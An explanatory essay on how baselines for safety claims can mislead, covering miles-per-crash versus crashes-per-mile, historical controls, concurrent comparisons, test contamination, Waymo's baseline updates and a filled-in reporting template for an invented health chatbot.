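Some companies, including Tesla, advertise miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two contain the same information, but differences in miles per crash are easy to misread, as an example from Scanlon and colleagues shows:

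| | Miles per crash, driverless | Miles per crash, human | Difference | Crashes avoided per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 250,000 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Second comparison | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 2 | 50% |

The gap is 250,000 miles in both rows, yet the second car avoids six times as many crashes over the same distance.

Crashes per mile are also easier to combine than miles per crash. If a fleet has 5 crashes of one kind and 10 of another per million miles, it has 15 in total. In miles per crash, the same fleet has one crash of the first kind every 200,000 miles and one of the second every 100,000. The combined figure is one every 67,000 miles or so, which can't be found by adding the two.

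Averaging miles per crash across different conditions can also mislead. Suppose a fleet drives half its miles on highways, with 1 crash per million miles, and half in cities, with 5. Its overall rate is 3 per million miles, or about one crash every 333,000 miles. Averaging the miles per crash for the two settings, 1,000,000 and 200,000, gives 600,000, which makes the fleet look almost twice as safe as it is. The same mistake can happen when averaging chatbot figures such as "one harmful answer per 50,000 messages".

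### Measuring both sides at the same time

An old baseline can mislead even if it was accurate when researchers measured it. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers can save time and money by using the records of earlier patients, known as historical controls, instead of recruiting a control group. But then anything else that has changed since those patients were ill can look like an effect of the new drug.

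Suppose 30% of patients with some illness died in 2015, and better nursing has since reduced this to 20%. A useless drug tested today against the 2015 records will seem to prevent a third of deaths. Adding more records from 2015 will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

Better diagnosis can also create an improvement that isn't real. Suppose a new scanner finds that 20 of 100 patients with apparently early cancer actually have advanced cancer, and 10 of those 20 survive:

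| Survivors | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 80 of 100 (80%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Advanced cancer | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| All patients | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

Survival rises in both groups although nobody lives longer, because the 20 patients who moved were sicker than the others in the early group but healthier than most in the advanced group. Standardisation makes the error worse here. With the old half-and-half weights, survival under the new scanner would appear to be 60%. An AI developer could make the same mistake if an updated filter moved borderline conversations from "routine" to "risky", since the harm rate would then fall in both categories.

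Trials avoid these problems by randomly assigning patients to the new or old treatment over the same period, so that both groups get the same nursing and scanner. The AI equivalent is a concurrent comparison, in which evaluators measure the system and its comparator at the same time with the same instrument. They should mix the two sets of answers and hide which system produced each one. If human judges became harsher at the rate Chatbot Arena's voters did, a six-month gap between measurements could add about 10 percentage points to the share of "both are bad" votes, even for the same pair of models.

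A developer can also compare models concurrently in real use by randomly assigning a small share of users to the old model. Those users get a model the developer believes is worse, however, and detecting a rare harm may require so many of them that the test is hard to justify. Sometimes the baseline condition is no longer available, as METR found when software developers refused to work without AI. An evaluator who has to use an old baseline should at least include its date in the claim.

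### Keeping old models and old tests usable

To rerun an old model fairly, a developer has to preserve its instructions, filters, tools and settings as well as its weights. Storage is cheap compared with training, but engineers must keep old software working, and the developer must protect a model that may have weaker safeguards than its current ones. Comparing each release with both the previous model and one fixed early model means testing three models instead of one.

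Evaluators can only partly reuse old conversations to test a new model. A user's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so it may make no sense after the new model's answer. Evaluators can compare only the first answers, or they can have another AI play the user, though the simulated user adds a source of error.

Tests also need protection, because developers may train new models on questions similar to the published ones. A fixed set of secret questions can reveal this. Suppose a model's failure rate falls from 10% to 2% on public questions but only from 10% to 7% on equally difficult secret ones. The reduction in failures that carries over to new questions is then closer to 30% than to 80%. However, outsiders can't judge whether secret questions are fair, and whoever runs the model may see them. An independent body could hold the questions, but they will still become dated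 as people find new ways to misuse AI.

Eventually the evaluator has to replace the test. Running at least one model on both the old test and the new one creates an overlap that connects the two:

| Failure rate | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0% | – |
| Model B | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Model C | – | 2.4% |

B fails 25% less often than A on the old test, and C fails 20% less often than B on the new one. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so C fails about 40% less often than A. Comparing C's 2.4% on the new test directly with A's 2.0% on the old one would make C look 20% worse.

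This calculation assumes that A and B would have the same ratio on both tests. The evaluator can check this by running A on the new test too. If the assumption holds, A should fail 4.0% of the time. If A fails only 3.2% of the time, C is 25% better than A on the new test, and the two tests measure partly different things. A longer overlap with more models makes such problems easier to notice, but the evaluator has to pay for both tests in the meantime.

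Evaluators can also report results against several baselines, such as the previous model, a fixed early model and current human practice. This makes it harder to hide a slow decline behind a favourable comparison with last year. But it also gives a company more results to choose from when it advertises, so the plan should name one main comparison.

### When to update or withdraw a claim

An evaluator can calculate in advance how far the baseline may fall before a claim becomes false. If *a* is the system's harm rate and *X* the claimed reduction, the claim "at least *X* safer" holds as long as the baseline *b* satisfies

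b ≥ a / (1 − X)

The claim that Waymo's cars have at least 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers holds only if the human baseline is at least 3.35 crashes per million miles (Waymo's rate of 0.67 divided by 0.2). The baseline is now 3.77, so a fall of just over 11% would make the claim false unless Waymo's rate also fell. Publishing the 3.35 threshold with the claim would let anyone with new crash data check whether the claim still holds.

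Other changes should also lead to a new calculation, such as a software update, a large shift in the usage mix or a new way of recording harm. Evaluators should decide in advance which changes call for an updated number and which end the claim. An expiry date covers changes that nobody foresaw. The EU code's six-month limit for replacing a reference model is one example.

### How Waymo changes its baseline

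Waymo's release notes are a good example of changing a baseline openly. The names of its data files give the period covered and the year of the human baseline, as in "202009-202506-2022benchmark". The notes link to earlier releases and to copies of the federal crash files used for them, which matter because companies can revise a crash report after filing it.

When Waymo began to weight the human baseline by location in October 2024, it published the old and new baselines side by side and kept the old comparison in its download files. It also added a file with its mileage in each small area, so outsiders could repeat the calculation.

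The same release made Waymo's record look slightly worse. The company began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes. It also added a crash in which a minibike hit a Waymo after the rider had fallen off. The Waymo hadn't caused the injury, but police databases would include such a crash, so leaving it out would have made the comparison unfair to human drivers. Feedback from two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, led to some of these changes. In January 2025 Waymo also reported that one file had wrongly left eight crashes out of the injury category, although the rates on its website were correct.

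When reporting rules change, the right response is sometimes to drop a comparison. Until June 2025, driverless companies had to report every crash that caused any damage. The new federal rule lets them leave out a crash with no injuries and no more than $1,000 of damage, unless it involved only one vehicle or their own car struck something. No human crash data follow such a rule, so Waymo announced in September 2025 that it would stop comparing its cars with human drivers on crashes of any severity. A less careful company could have kept the comparison and advertised a fall in reported crashes that came from the new rule. An answer to a common question on Waymo's website still lists this comparison among the downloads.

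Baselines weighted by location can also change even when the method stays the same, as San Francisco's injury baseline probably did in the first half of 2026. In an update during that period, Waymo said it had unified its Bay Area service area and begun serving airports. A company can isolate the effect of such changes by also calculating each new baseline with the previous quarter's weights. Any remaining change must come from the human crash or mileage data.

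### What an outsider still can't check

Waymo reports its own mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that no rule requires companies to report their miles or whether a human was supervising. But a modest error in the mileage wouldn't change the paper's main result. If Waymo's true mileage were 10% lower than reported, its injury crash rate would be 0.74 instead of 0.67, and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

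Some of Waymo's crash categories also depend on private evidence. The company watches its own video to find airbags that deployed in a third vehicle. Since the federal form dropped its question about police involvement, Waymo has relied partly on internal records to judge which crashes the police probably recorded.

The headline figures also combine all the software versions Waymo has used since 2020, which can hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo had driven about 221 million miles by the end of March 2026 and 271 million by the end of June. If its injury rate had been 0.67 through March and then doubled, the combined rate would have risen only to 0.80, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 79%. Outsiders can look for such a jump by subtracting an archived release from the latest one. But Waymo's descriptions of its data files don't list a software version for each crash, so outsiders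 couldn't easily tell whether an update was responsible.

IIHS president David Harkey considers the current data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Outsiders usually have even less data on chatbots, with no equivalent of the federal crash reports and no public count of risky conversations. Scanlon and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers access to driverless-car companies' data. A chatbot auditor would need access to usage records, the old model and the secret test questions.

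### A filled-in template

Suppose a company wants to replace Alba 2, an invented health chatbot, with Alba 3. It tests both models on the same 10,000 routine and 10,000 urgent questions in the same week. Doctors judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them:

| Questions | Share of use in June 2026 | Alba 2, dangerous answers per 10,000 | Alba 3, dangerous answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
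| Routine | 90% | 20 | 12 |
| Urgent | 10% | 300 | 120 |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | 48 | 22.8 |

The company also tests Alba 1, the first version, on all the questions and has nurses answer 4,000 of them. The intervals below are approximate and account only for chance. Alba 3 gives dangerous answers much less often than Alba 2, but the company expects so many more people to use it that the total number of dangerous answers will rise.

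| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | In October 2026, Alba 3 gave 53% fewer dangerous answers than Alba 2 (95% interval 34% to 66%) |
| Decision | Whether to replace Alba 2 with Alba 3 |
| System | Alba 3.0, with the website's instructions and filters |
| Main comparator | Alba 2.4, with the same instructions and filters |
| Harm | An answer that at least two of three doctors think could cause serious injury if followed |
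| Exposure and usage mix | Per 10,000 answers; 90% routine and 10% urgent, as in June 2026 |
| Period and instrument | 5–9 October 2026; same secret questions and same doctors for both models |
| Plan | Published on 1 September 2026; no changes |
| Rates | 22.8 against 48; rate ratio 0.475; 25.2 fewer per 10,000 answers |
| Fixed early baseline | 75% fewer than Alba 1 (65% to 81%) |
| Human baseline | 20% more than nurses with their usual tools, including AI (from 43% fewer to 154% more, so no clear difference) |
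| Expected total | 5,700 dangerous answers a month from 2.5 million answers; Alba 2 gave an estimated 4,800 from 1 million |
| Recalculate if | Urgent questions exceed 15% of use, or the doctors or questions change; test both models on both versions during any change |
| Claim ends | When the model, instructions or filters change without a new test, and no later than 31 October 2027 |
| Outsiders can check | The plan, the scoring guide, the results for each category and a sample of retired questions |
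| Outsiders can't check | The usage mix and the number of answers, which come from the company's own records |
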